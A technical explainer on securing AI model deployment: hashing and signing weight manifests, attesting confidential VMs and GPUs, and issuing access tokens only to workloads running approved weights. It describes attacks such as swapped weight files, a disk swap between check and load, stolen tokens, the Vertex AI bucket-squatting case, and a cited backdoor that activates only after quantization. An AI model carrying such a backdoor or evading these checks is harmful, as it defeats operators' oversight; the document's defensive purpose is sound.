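# Pinning Model Weight Hashes and Issuing Tokens Only to Attested AI Workloads

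## What model digests, attestation and access tokens each prove

A deployed AI model consists of a program and a set of weights, the billions of numbers set during training that the program combines with each input to compute an answer. Changing the weights changes the model, even if the program, the server's name and its network address stay the same. An operator who has tested one set of weights therefore wants to prevent any other set from running in its place, and wants the company's other services to refuse access to any machine running different weights.

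Pinning the weights means recording a cryptographic hash of the approved files, called the model digest, and refusing to run files with a different hash. In remote attestation, a machine's hardware signs a statement of what the machine has loaded. An access token is a short-lived credential that one service uses to call another. The operator first computes and approves the digest. The serving machine then hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the digest in a hardware-signed report. A checking service compares the report with the approved values, and a token issuer grants a token only if they match. Each step proves something narrow, and many failures come from treating one step as proof of another.

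The running example is a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, which take up 140 GB. The operator keeps them in cloud storage as 30 files of just under 5 GB each. A virtual machine with a GPU, the processor that does the model's arithmetic, loads the files at start-up. The operator rents this hardware from a cloud provider. To answer questions about customers, the model has to read from a customer records service, which rejects any request without a token.

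### Digests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A SHA-256 hash is therefore enough to identify a model's weights, even if they take up 140 GB.

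A matching digest proves that the files being checked are the same files somebody hashed earlier. Anyone who has the files can repeat the calculation without a secret or special hardware. The digest doesn't prove that the model is any good. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, draws on Sadeghi and Stüble's 2004 observation that a program's digest is "just an identifier, not a semantic guarantee". The same is true of weights. If someone planted a backdoor during training, the digest still correctly identifies the backdoored model. Imamura's own concern is that outsiders who never see a proprietary file cannot compute its digest, so they have to trust the supplier to tell them which digest is correct.

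A digital signature shows who signed a file. The signer holds a private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key's holder signed exactly those bytes. In the example, the operator lists the hashes of all 30 files in a manifest and signs it, which proves that someone holding the operator's key approved those files. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the signed statement is true. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving to customers which model answered them, rejects signed receipts from the model's provider because they come from "the party whose cheating we want to detect". A signature also doesn't prove that the signed files are in use, since a server could keep all 30 on disk and load a different file into memory to answer requests.

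### What the hardware can sign

The hypervisor, the program that runs many virtual machines on one physical host, can read and change everything in an ordinary virtual machine's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated region meant to prevent this, and a confidential VM is a whole virtual machine inside one. In AMD's version, the memory controller encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and the hardware detects tampering (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). NVIDIA's confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU. The link between the processor and the GPU carries only encrypted data, and the weights are also protected in GPU memory (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

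Isolation alone tells a distant party nothing, because an impostor can claim it too. Hence the measurement. While the host builds an AMD confidential VM, a separate security processor on the chip hashes the VM's initial memory one page at a time, and each step folds in the result of the step before:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions)

The final value changes if a byte changes, a page moves or the pages load in a different order. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system kernel and its command line, the initial ramdisk (a small starting file system) and the processor's starting state. It does not cover files that the VM loads after boot, including the 140 GB of weights, so adding the weights' digest to the report requires another mechanism.

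The running VM can then request a report of about one kilobyte from the security processor, signed with a key derived from secrets fused into the chip. This report is the evidence. It contains the measurement, the firmware versions and 64 bytes of data chosen by the workload. The workload often uses this space for a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The checking service sends the nonce and checks that the signed report contains it, which rules out the replay of an earlier report.

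A fresh nonce proves that a statement was signed recently, but not that its contents were measured recently. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses that digest in every later statement, each with a fresh nonce. This is reasonable, since hashing 140 GB on every request would be slow. However, each statement describes the weights as they were at start-up, so something else has to guarantee that they have not changed in memory since.

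Valid evidence proves that a genuine chip from a known vendor started a VM with this exact initial state. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". Similarly, *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) says that attestation certifies the installed software but not what the device computes afterwards; a stronger technique, proof of execution, also has the hardware attest that a named function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. For pinned weights, the more pressing problem is that the firmware, the kernel and the serving program may all match while the program has loaded last month's model instead of the pinned one. The GPU's own report does not rule this out, because, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), it shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is in confidential mode and in an expected state.

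*FlashProve-Next* rightly objects that attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's root keys and firmware. Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative that can show a computation was correct without revealing the weights, but they are slow. In the most efficient system that *FlashProve-Next* cites, the per-GPU proving time is about 71 to 93 times as long as an eight-GPU server needs to process the prompt. That system also proves an integer approximation of the model. For a service that must answer customers today, hardware evidence is the practical choice, even though it requires trusting the vendor.

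The signatures themselves have become a little less certain. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a joint statement of 2 December in which US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is valid but declined to name the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Regardless of these discoveries, a large quantum computer could break ECDSA P-384, which AMD uses to sign its reports. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the US standards agency's plan for replacing such signatures. Digests look more secure, since the US suite of quantum-resistant algorithms that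 Stern (2026) presents has a new signature scheme, ML-DSA-87, but relies on the established SHA-384 and SHA-512 for hashing.

### Who checks whom

The vocabulary for all this comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe an architecture for remote attestation that names roles and messages and leaves the protocol open. Its main roles map onto the example like this:

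| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The confidential VM and its GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign | The makers of the processor and the GPU |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved values | The operator's release team |
| Verifier | Checks evidence and signs an attestation result | A checking service that the operator runs |
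| Relying party | Decides what to grant on the strength of the result | The token issuer |

A reference value is a measurement or digest that someone approved in advance. The model digest becomes one when the release team signs off on it. The processor and the GPU each produce their own evidence, so the machine is what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device, in which one part collects the others' evidence and passes it all on. The records service does not appear in the table because it receives only a token, never evidence.

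Here the operator approves the digest, runs the verifier and sets the issuer's rules. The scheme can therefore give the operator good grounds to believe that the cloud provider has not cheated. It gives the operator's customers much less assurance, because the operator decides what counts as approved. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) sees a conflict of interest in the same position, where a public agency maintains the list of approved hashes for its own grant-scoring model. Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian to maintain the list.

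A workload's evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the workload sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed attestation result, and passes that result to the relying party. In the background-check model, the workload sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and gets the result back directly. *Remote Attestation for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Novak, Deshpande and Birkholz, 2025), an unfinished IETF draft, applies both models to issuing credentials. The workload makes two exchanges in the passport model, one with the verifier and one with the issuer, but only one in the background-check model, where the issuer contacts the verifier itself.

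A workload can keep a passport-style result and show it to several services, which reduces the verifier's work. But if the verifier signs a result at 9:00 that is valid for an hour, and the operator withdraws the model digest at 9:10, the issuer will still accept the result at 9:50 unless it sets a stricter age limit. With a background check, the issuer can get a fresh result for each request, but the verifier must be available every time the issuer issues a token. The issuer also handles the raw evidence, which may reveal firmware versions useful to an attacker. The background check seems the better fit for the example, since the issuer's purpose is to refuse a machine whose digest has lost its approval.

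Either way, Birkholz and colleagues have the relying party treat an attester as non-compliant until it receives an authentic result that satisfies its policy. A workload therefore gets no token if the verifier is unreachable or the check fails.

### What the token adds

An access token is a short piece of signed text, often in the JSON Web Token format, that names the workload, the service it may call and when the permission expires. The records service checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time before it answers, and doesn't need to know anything about chips, kernels or weights. Novak and colleagues want the identity in a credential to stay the same across authorised updates, so that a rule can refer to "Payroll Application" instead of a firmware version. The records service then needs no new rule each time the operator ships a model. However, it cannot detect a wrong digest, so it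 relies on the issuer to have checked.

A valid access token proves that the issuer granted a permission that has not expired. It does not prove that the sender is the workload it was issued to. Anyone who holds a plain bearer token can use it, so a copy of the serving program running different weights on an unattested machine can read customer records with a token stolen from the original. To prevent this, the issuer can tie the token to a private key that only the attested workload holds.

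### The adversaries

Someone with write access to the storage bucket can replace one of the 30 files with an altered version of the same name and size, without any access to the running machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) assumes an attacker with complete control over the storage and the network, which is the sensible assumption here too. A digest check at load time detects the altered file, and also detects when a deployment script fetches the wrong release by mistake.

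The malicious host administrator works for the cloud provider, or has broken into it, and controls the hypervisor. That person can pause the VM, take snapshots of it, control its disks and network, and start a different VM in its place. SEV-SNP is designed to stop the administrator from reading the guest's memory or changing it unnoticed, and any verifier that compares the measurement with the expected value can detect a substituted VM. The TEE does not protect data on disk in this way, so the administrator can also do anything the file-swapper can. The host can also switch the machine off at any time, which no TEE prevents. According to Asad and colleagues, SEV-SNP does not defend against invasive physical attacks on the chip and its memory.

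An attacker with a stolen token can call the records service directly, without presenting attestation evidence. A stolen administrator account is worse, because the attacker can edit the rules to approve any digest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an equivalent attack on encrypted weights, in which an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud account finds the encrypted files, edits one policy on the key service, and decrypts them.

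The last adversary is a careless operator who means no harm. The operator might leave the VM in debug mode, which lets the host inspect it, or write a rule that accepts requests from outside the TEE. The operator might also retire a software image because of a security flaw but forget to withdraw its approval, so an attacker can start the old image, exploit the flaw and pass the check. In all these cases, the signatures are genuine and the comparisons succeed because the mistake is in the approved values or the rules.

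## Computing, signing and approving the digest of a model

Before a service can refuse the wrong weights, someone has to decide which weights are right and record a value that identifies them. In the running example, the release team does this on a machine it trusts, using the 30 finished weight files. A mistake here is hard to catch because every later check compares a machine's weights with the value the team recorded.

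### From 140 GB to one digest

The obvious way to compute a model's digest is to feed all its files, one after another, into a single SHA-256 hash. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), allows this for small models. It is slow for large models because each step of the calculation needs the result of the previous one. A mismatch also doesn't show which file is wrong.

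Hashing each file separately solves both problems. Several processor cores can hash files at once, a failed check identifies the bad file, and a server that needs only some of the files can check only those. But 30 separate hashes don't record that the files belong together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) objects to signing files one at a time because users can then mix signed files that were never meant to work together. If 29 files came from this month's release and one from last month's, all 30 would pass, even though nobody had tested that combination.

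A manifest fixes the whole set. The team lists every file's path and hash in a fixed order and format, then hashes the list:

file hash = SHA-256(contents of the file)

model digest = SHA-256(every path with its file hash, in the fixed order)

CoSAI calls the second value a root hash and suggests using it wherever another document has to refer to the model.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. A machine can then check one block without reading the others. With 4 KB blocks, 140 GB makes about 34 million blocks, and checking any one of them takes 26 other hashes, or 832 bytes. This suits an operating system that checks disk blocks as it reads them. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an IETF draft that expired in October, proposes a tree with one leaf per layer of the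 model. Its root depends on the weights and not on how they are split into files, so repacking the 30 files as 10 would leave it unchanged, but the hashing tool has to understand the file format.

For the example, the manifest is the best choice. The server loads all 30 files in full, so checking single blocks gains little, and people can read a manifest and compare it with the last one. With invented hashes, shortened to fit, it might look like this:

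```
weights-00001-of-00030.safetensors   4c1f…a92e
weights-00002-of-00030.safetensors   b07d…13c8
   (27 more weight files)
weights-00030-of-00030.safetensors   e95a…7f04
config.json                          1d62…c5b1
tokenizer.json                       83ee…0a4d
chat_template.jinja                  f218…96b7
```

The full list has 33 lines and is a little over 3 KB. Any change to a file changes its line in the list, which changes the model digest.

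The free tool model-signing produces such lists. It comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Sigstore timed an early version on Falcon-7B, a 14 GB model, with a single run for each setting. Multiplying by ten gives a rough estimate for 140 GB:

| Machine | Hashing | Time to verify 14 GB | Estimate for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 virtual processors | Serial | 11.8 s | 2 minutes |
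| 48 virtual processors | Parallel, in 1 GB pieces | 1.8 s | 18 seconds |
| 2 virtual processors | Serial | 122 s | 20 minutes |
| 2 virtual processors | Parallel, in 1 GB pieces | 123 s | 20 minutes |

The 18-second estimate is probably optimistic. It requires storage that delivers almost 8 GB per second, and the operating system may already have cached the 14 GB in the larger test machine's 200 GB of memory. On the small machine, parallel hashing saved no time, perhaps because disk speed was the limit. If the example's VM reads 2 GB per second from storage, reading alone takes 70 seconds, and parallel hashing adds little time to that.

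The hashing settings affect the digest as well as the speed. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the tool hashes whole files with SHA-256 by default, but it can also hash 1 GB pieces or use the BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 hash functions. Hashing the example's weights in pieces would give 150 entries instead of 30, so identical files would have a different model digest. The team should record the settings with the digest. Otherwise a correct model may fail the check, and someone under pressure may switch the check off.

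### What the manifest has to cover

The same weights can behave very differently depending on the small files around them. Each of the following belongs in the pin:

| Component | What it does | What can change unnoticed if the pin omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Sets the model's dimensions and details such as how it tracks word positions | Answers about long documents could become unreliable, or the loader could fetch different code |
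| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbered pieces that the model reads, and back | Swapping the numbers for "yes" and "no" could reverse the model's answers |
| Chat template | Arranges the operator's instructions and the user's messages into one text | A hidden instruction could enter every conversation |
| Adapters | Add a small set of extra weights that modify the main ones | An approved model could behave like an entirely different fine-tune |
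| Loading code | Reads the files and builds the model in memory | The code could do anything, including load other weights after the check |

Adapters are easy to forget because they are often less than a hundredth of the size of the main weights. Some models come with their own loading code in Python files, which belong in the manifest. Loading code can also be in the serving program, which usually comes with the virtual machine's software. In that case, the operator also needs a measurement of that software.

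A manifest also has to rule out extra files. By default, model-signing skips only files that belong to Git, and it stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, a file that points to another. Sigstore's *Releases* records that version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore any file that is in the folder but not in the manifest. An operator should leave this option off when checking a model before loading it, because otherwise an attacker can add an unlisted adapter or Python file and the model will still pass verification. Some loaders pick up such files by name.

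Signatures and test reports are a reasonable exception. ralphbean (2025), a contributor to the project, proposed leaving them out of the signed set by default, so that people can add new reports later without invalidating the original signature.

### Signing the manifest

The release team still has to get the manifest to the people and machines that will use it, and an attacker who can alter the weights on the way can probably alter a text file too. Hence the signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a common format for it from the Open Source Security Foundation. The tool builds a signature as follows:

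1. It lists the files in the model's folder and hashes each one.
2. It writes the paths and hashes into an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about files.
3. It signs the statement and wraps the statement and signature together in a DSSE envelope (the letters stand for Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
4. It puts the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds whatever a recipient needs to check the signature, such as the signer's public key or certificate.
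5. It saves the bundle as a separate file, normally called `model.sig`, and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

The signer can use an ordinary private key, a company certificate or a key held in a hardware device. Sigstore recommends "keyless" signing, which avoids guarding a key for years. The signer, either a person or an automated workflow, proves its identity to a login provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate for that identity that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log whose entries nobody can edit, so a recipient can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

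Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* argues that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. This is a little too strong, since the log can only help stop an insider if someone reads it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells signers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity. The tool also works with a private Sigstore installation, which would suit an operator who doesn't want to announce every internal release.

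To verify a model, the tool checks the signature on the bundle. It then hashes the files again and compares the hashes with the signed list, and every entry has to match. Red Hat demonstrated this with one of IBM's Granite models. Verification succeeded on the signed copy but failed with a "signature mismatch" error after `config.json` was deleted, although the weights were intact.

The verifier has to check who made the signature as well as whether it is valid. Suppose an attacker replaces one of the 30 files, computes a new manifest, signs it with a personal Google account and uploads the new `model.sig`. The signature is mathematically valid and every hash matches, so only the signer's identity is wrong. A verifier that accepts any valid signature would accept this model. Verification therefore has to fail for an unexpected identity, just as it does for a broken signature.

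Sigstore's *model_signing* offers default settings for hashing and signing but none for verification, so the person verifying must state the expected key, certificate or identity. For keyless signatures, they must also state the login provider, since a different provider might vouch for the same email address. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, tells users of its Granite models to require a specific IBM email address and IBM's own login service.

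In the running example, the best identity to expect is that of the automated release workflow. On GitHub, this identity names the repository, the workflow file and the branch, so a model signed from an engineer's laptop or a test branch also fails verification. The operator should store the expected identity with the deployment rules, because an attacker who can replace the model can also replace an identity stored next to it.

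According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the format to sign every model it has published in its own catalogue since March 2025. One is a 131 GB version of Llama 3.1, close to the size of the example. In version 1.0 of the tool, the command-line program could report success even when the signature check had failed, and a deployment script relying on that report would have loaded the altered model. Sigstore fixed this in version 1.0.1. An operator should pin the verification tool as well, and test it on a deliberately altered model before trusting it.

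### Names, tags and branches

A service that loads a model by name, such as "support-model, version 3" or the main branch of a repository, has not pinned the model, because whoever controls the name can point it to different files. A branch moves with each new commit. The owner of a tag can delete it and recreate it to point to something else, and anyone with write access to a storage bucket can usually overwrite a file under the same path. Names are still useful to people, so it is sensible to look up the name once, at approval, and deploy by digest from then on.

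In 2026, security researchers at Palo Alto Networks found a flaw in the Python library, or SDK, that developers use to upload models to Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for training and serving models. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* explains that if a developer didn't choose a storage bucket, the SDK used one with a predictable name, made up of the project's ID and the region. The SDK checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the project's ID could create the bucket first, in their own account, and open it to other users.

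The victim's SDK then uploaded the model to the attacker's bucket. In the researchers' test, the attacker's program detected the new file after about 0.8 seconds and had replaced it by 1.4 seconds. Google's service read the replacement at about 2.5 seconds. The file was a Python pickle, which can run code when opened, so deploying the model ran the attacker's code on the serving machine. That code stole an access token that let the researchers read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project.

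The attack worked only if the default bucket did not already exist and the developer had not named another, both of which are likely in a new project. Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March, after confirming it in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the SDK. Google added a random part to the bucket's name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April, in version 1.148.0. The Hacker News (2026) noted that neither company had listed a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Operators who rely on those numbers to find vulnerable software could easily have missed the flaw.

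Google's fixes secure the place where the file is stored, whereas a pinned digest would have protected the file itself wherever it went, because the genuine model and its replacement have different hashes. The developer has to compute the digest before the upload, since hashing the copy in the bucket a few seconds later would have pinned the attacker's file. The serving machine has to compare digests before it opens the file, because opening a pickle file can run malicious code. CoSAI likewise recommends signing as early as possible and verifying again just before loading, and it gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that an operator can add. The `.safetensors` files in the example hold only numbers and descriptions of them, so opening one doesn't run code.

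### Linking converted weights to their source

Operators often change a model before they deploy it. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so at 4 bits the example's 140 GB shrink to roughly 35 GB. Fine-tuning trains the model further, and merging combines an adapter or another model with the main weights. Each produces new files with new hashes, and the new digest shows no connection to the old one. An approval of the original therefore does not cover the modified version.

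The usual remedy is a signed record of the conversion. CoSAI describes a general form in which a named party states that it produced a model from certain inputs by a certain process. Each further conversion adds another record, so a reader can trace the model back to the original. Sharif's draft describes a more detailed record for quantization, which contains the digests of the source weights, the quantized weights and the conversion tool. It also lists the average and maximum change in each layer's weights, and a recipient should reject a model if those errors exceed a set limit.

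The error limits would catch a crude substitution, but they are weaker against a careful attacker. Sharif cites research in which a model looked harmless at full precision and behaved maliciously once quantized, with a success rate of 88.7%. An attacker can prepare the original model so that ordinary rounding brings out the bad behaviour. The conversion is then done correctly, the errors look normal and the record is accurate, so the operator has to test the quantized model itself.

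A signed record also requires trusting whoever made the conversion. If the tool always gives the same output for the same input, somebody else can repeat the conversion and compare digests. Otherwise, the conversion can run inside a TEE, as *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes. The TEE receives the encrypted weights, quantizes them, hashes both versions and signs a statement that links the two hashes. Anyone who trusts the hardware and has checked the conversion program can then accept the link without seeing the weights.

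### Tying a digest to test results

A matching digest identifies the weights but doesn't show that they are safe. A signature doesn't show that either. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Assurance about behaviour has to come from testing, and the digest identifies which weights were tested.

Within one company, the release team can write the test results next to the digest. But an outsider may not believe those results, and the model's owner may not want to hand over the weights for an independent test. Schnabl and colleagues solve this with a second use of the TEE. The owner sends in the encrypted weights, and an auditor sends in the encrypted test program and questions, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test, hashes everything it used and signs a statement tying those hashes to the score. The statement goes into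 a public log. When a customer later uses the service, another TEE hashes the weights it loaded and shuts down if the hash doesn't match that of the tested weights.

They built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had to run the model without a GPU. It tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU:

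| | 4-bit model in the enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (pieces of text) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At those prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the same kind of processor without an enclave, at $2.61. The enclave roughly doubles the cost, and most of the remaining difference comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. For a test that runs once per release, even the 48-fold cost may be acceptable.

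The design seems too generous in letting a provider deploy the full-precision model while presenting the audit of its quantized version as a valid approximation. In the prototype, the two versions' MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because of other settings. The quantization attack that Sharif cites also shows that the two versions of a model can be made to differ deliberately. A cautious operator would attach a score only to the digest of the model that was tested.

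Imamura's October 2026 paper, *Attestable Audit*, is mainly about proprietary programs, but one of its three examples applies its method, property-based attestation, to the proprietary weights of a language model. The method gets its name because a customer learns that the model has some property, as well as learning its digest. The auditing program is public, so anyone can inspect it and compute its measurement. It runs in a TEE, reads the private weights and issues a certificate stating that weights with a given digest got a given score under specified test settings. The serving machine later reports the digest of the weights it has loaded, and the customer's verifier checks that the certificate contains the same digest. The developer needs to run the audit only once, however many machines serve the model.

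Even with the certificate, a developer can run 20 different audits and show customers only the best result, so Imamura advises customers to specify in advance which tests they require. A certificate can also lapse while the weights stay the same. If the chip's maker stops trusting the firmware the audit ran on, the developer has to repeat the audit on an updated machine. Imamura has so far only sketched the use with model weights, and the prototype runs a security scanner on Python code. Schnabl and colleagues have stronger evidence that the idea works for language models, although only for a small one.

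### The approved list and how to revoke a digest

The release team now has a digest, a signature and some test results, but it still needs a list of the digests that are currently allowed to run. A signature cannot serve as that list, because last year's model also has a valid signature from the same release workflow. If the verifier checked only the signature, an attacker could bring back any earlier release, including one that the operator withdrew because of a dangerous fault.

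Each entry on the list should contain the model digest, the hashing settings, the expected signer and the services that may use the model. It should also point to the test results and, for converted weights, to the digest of the source. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, ralphbean proposes keeping each supporting document as a separate signed statement with the model's root hash as its subject. A test report from March and a conversion record from June can then refer to the same model without anyone signing the weights again.

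The list of approved digests needs at least as much protection as the weights, because adding one line to it makes any model acceptable. It seems sensible to require two people to approve each change and to deny edit access to the accounts that deploy models. The team should also sign the list and give each version a number and an expiry date. Without the number and date, an attacker could give the verifier a genuine but outdated copy that still includes a withdrawn model.

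To revoke a model, the team marks its entry as withdrawn and publishes a new edition. Revoking the signing key instead would also revoke every good model signed with it. Sharif's draft describes how to withdraw keys but not digests, so an operator who follows it would have to add a way to withdraw digests.

The verifier should reject every digest that is not on the list of approved digests. A list of forbidden digests works badly for weights because an attacker can change one unimportant bit in a forbidden model and get a new digest that is not on the list, while the model behaves as before. Imamura notes that such lists are useful for blocking software versions with known flaws, and they stop somebody from installing an old library by mistake.

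Revocation also has to extend to models derived from the revoked one. If testers find a backdoor in the 16-bit original, the 4-bit version and every fine-tune of the original are suspect too, and the team can find them quickly only if their entries name the source. How soon a revocation reaches running machines depends on how long tokens and stored attestation results remain valid. The team should also keep an earlier release approved and ready to load, so that the service still has a model it can run after a faulty one is withdrawn.

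## Making the machine load only the approved weights and report their digest

The model digest is now on the approved list, but the list has no effect until the serving machine checks its weight files against it. A confidential VM's launch measurement doesn't cover the weights, because it is final before the running system connects to storage and reads them. Two VMs that boot the same software and then load different models therefore have the same launch measurement.

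Tinfoil (2026), which serves models from TEEs, explains its solution in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. The operator puts the expected hash of the weights, and the code that checks the weights against it, into the part of the VM that the hardware measures. The evidence then shows that the VM started with a check for one particular set of weights, even though the weights arrived later. The code can check all the files once at start-up or check each block of the disk as the machine reads it.

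### Hashing every file at start-up

In the running example, a start-up program rebuilds the manifest from the files on disk and computes the model digest. If a single byte is wrong, the digest differs from the expected one, so the program exits and the model server never starts.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the weights at start-up and includes the model's adapter in the hash. Its prototype took 58 to 65 seconds to hash models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If those were 16-bit weights, the prototype hashed roughly a quarter of a gigabyte per second, and the example's 140 GB would take eight to ten minutes. Sigstore's tool was more than four times as fast on its larger test machine, even with serial hashing, so the delay probably comes from the prototype's Python code or hardware rather than SHA-256.

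If a machine runs several models, a single digest reported at start-up doesn't show which model produced a given output. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a test environment in which regulators can check what an AI agent did. One model plans the agent's actions, another carries them out and a third judges whether they comply with the law. The record of each inference includes the hash of the weights that produced it. The verifier compares this hash with that of the model the developer claims to have used, so it can detect an unapproved judge even if the planner is approved.

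### The gap between check and use

The malicious host administrator controls the VM's disk and can exploit any design that reads the files from it twice. Suppose the start-up program reads all 30 files to hash them, and the model server then opens the same files to load them. A VM with 128 GB of memory cannot keep all 140 GB from the first read, so it has to read some of the data from the disk again. The administrator supplies the genuine file 17 for the first read and an altered version for the second. The evidence then contains the approved digest while the GPU holds the altered weights.

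Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Tinfoil cites it as the reason not to rely on signed model files alone, since a hostile hypervisor can change the disk after the signature check. This is a fair objection to running a signature tool as a separate step before loading, because the disk is then read twice. A better loader could read each file once, copying it into the VM's protected memory, hashing that copy and sending the same copy to the GPU. It could handle one 5 GB file at a time, so 128 GB of memory would be plenty.

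*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* applies this rule to users' private data. Its system hashes the copy in protected memory and checks data too large to fit there against the digest at each access. Applying the rule to weights requires modifying the model server, which must also refuse requests until every file has passed its hash check.

### Checking each block with dm-verity

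The Linux kernel feature dm-verity avoids changes to the server. The operator puts the model's files in a read-only disk image, builds a hash tree over the image and gives the kernel the root hash. Whenever a program reads from the image, the kernel fetches the block, hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. The program gets the data if every hash matches, and otherwise gets an input/output error, as it would from a broken disk. Android phones have checked their system software this way since 2013.

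The tree is wider than one that hashes values in pairs. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a block of 4,096 bytes holds 128 of them, and each level of the tree needs only 1/128 as many blocks as the level below. For 140 GB, ignoring the small overhead of the file system, the numbers are:

| Level | Blocks of 4,096 bytes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 | 140 GB |
| Hashes of the weight blocks | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
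| Hashes of the level above in this table | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| Hashes of those 2,087 blocks | 17 | 70 KB |
| Hashes of those 17 blocks | 1 | 4 KB |

The root hash is the hash of the single block in the last row. The four levels of hash blocks take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights. Checking a single block from scratch takes five hashes, one for the block itself and one at each level above it. Reading the whole model takes little more than one hash per block, because the kernel can keep the hash blocks it has already checked.

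The hash tree can stay on the same untrusted disk as the weights. An attacker who alters a block can recompute every hash above it, but that changes the root hash, and the kernel checks it against the one it received at boot.

This closes the gap between check and use, at least as far as the VM's memory. The kernel hands over the same bytes it has just checked, and it rechecks any block it has to read from the disk again. However, if an altered block is near the end of file 30, the server may have loaded 139 GB before the error occurs, so it must treat the error as fatal and not carry on with a partly loaded model. dm-verity also doesn't detect damage in blocks that no program reads, but such damage can't affect the model.

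### Modelwrap, a worked case

Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap applies dm-verity to model weights. It downloads a model from Hugging Face at a specific commit, checks the files against the site's checksums and arranges them in a standard layout. It then writes them to a read-only disk image and computes the root hash. According to Tinfoil's guide for operators, the same model and layout versions always give the same root hash, so anyone can rebuild the image of a public model and compare the hashes.

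The operator copies the root hash into a configuration file, `tinfoil-config.yml`, which also lists the software to run. Tinfoil's technical documentation gives the boot sequence:

1. The processor measures the firmware, which then loads the kernel and the initial ramdisk. The measurement covers these too, along with the kernel's command line, which contains the SHA-256 hash of the configuration file.
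2. The boot process hashes the configuration file on disk and compares the result with the hash on the command line.
3. The kernel attaches the weights as a read-only volume and uses dm-verity to check them against the root hash in the configuration file.
4. The model server starts and reads the weights, and the kernel checks each block.

The boot process also checks each GPU's own evidence, and stops if a GPU isn't in confidential mode.

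A few dozen bytes on the command line fix the configuration file, which contains the root hash. The root hash fixes the tree and all 34 million blocks of the weights. To change the model, the operator has to publish a new release with a new measurement.

Tinfoil's image builds took 5 seconds for a 549 MB model, about 4 minutes for 183 GB and 13 minutes for 554 GB. At those speeds, the example's 140 GB would take a little over 3 minutes, once per release. Loading time matters more because a server loads the weights every time it starts. In Tinfoil's test on a fast disk with nothing yet in memory, loading took about 80% longer with verification. The example's 70-second read would then take about 126 seconds. The slowdown may be smaller in practice, since a processor waiting for a slower disk has more time to hash. Tinfoil also expects version 6.19 of the Linux kernel to improve these reads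 by roughly 35%. Once the weights are in GPU memory, verification adds nothing to the time per answer.

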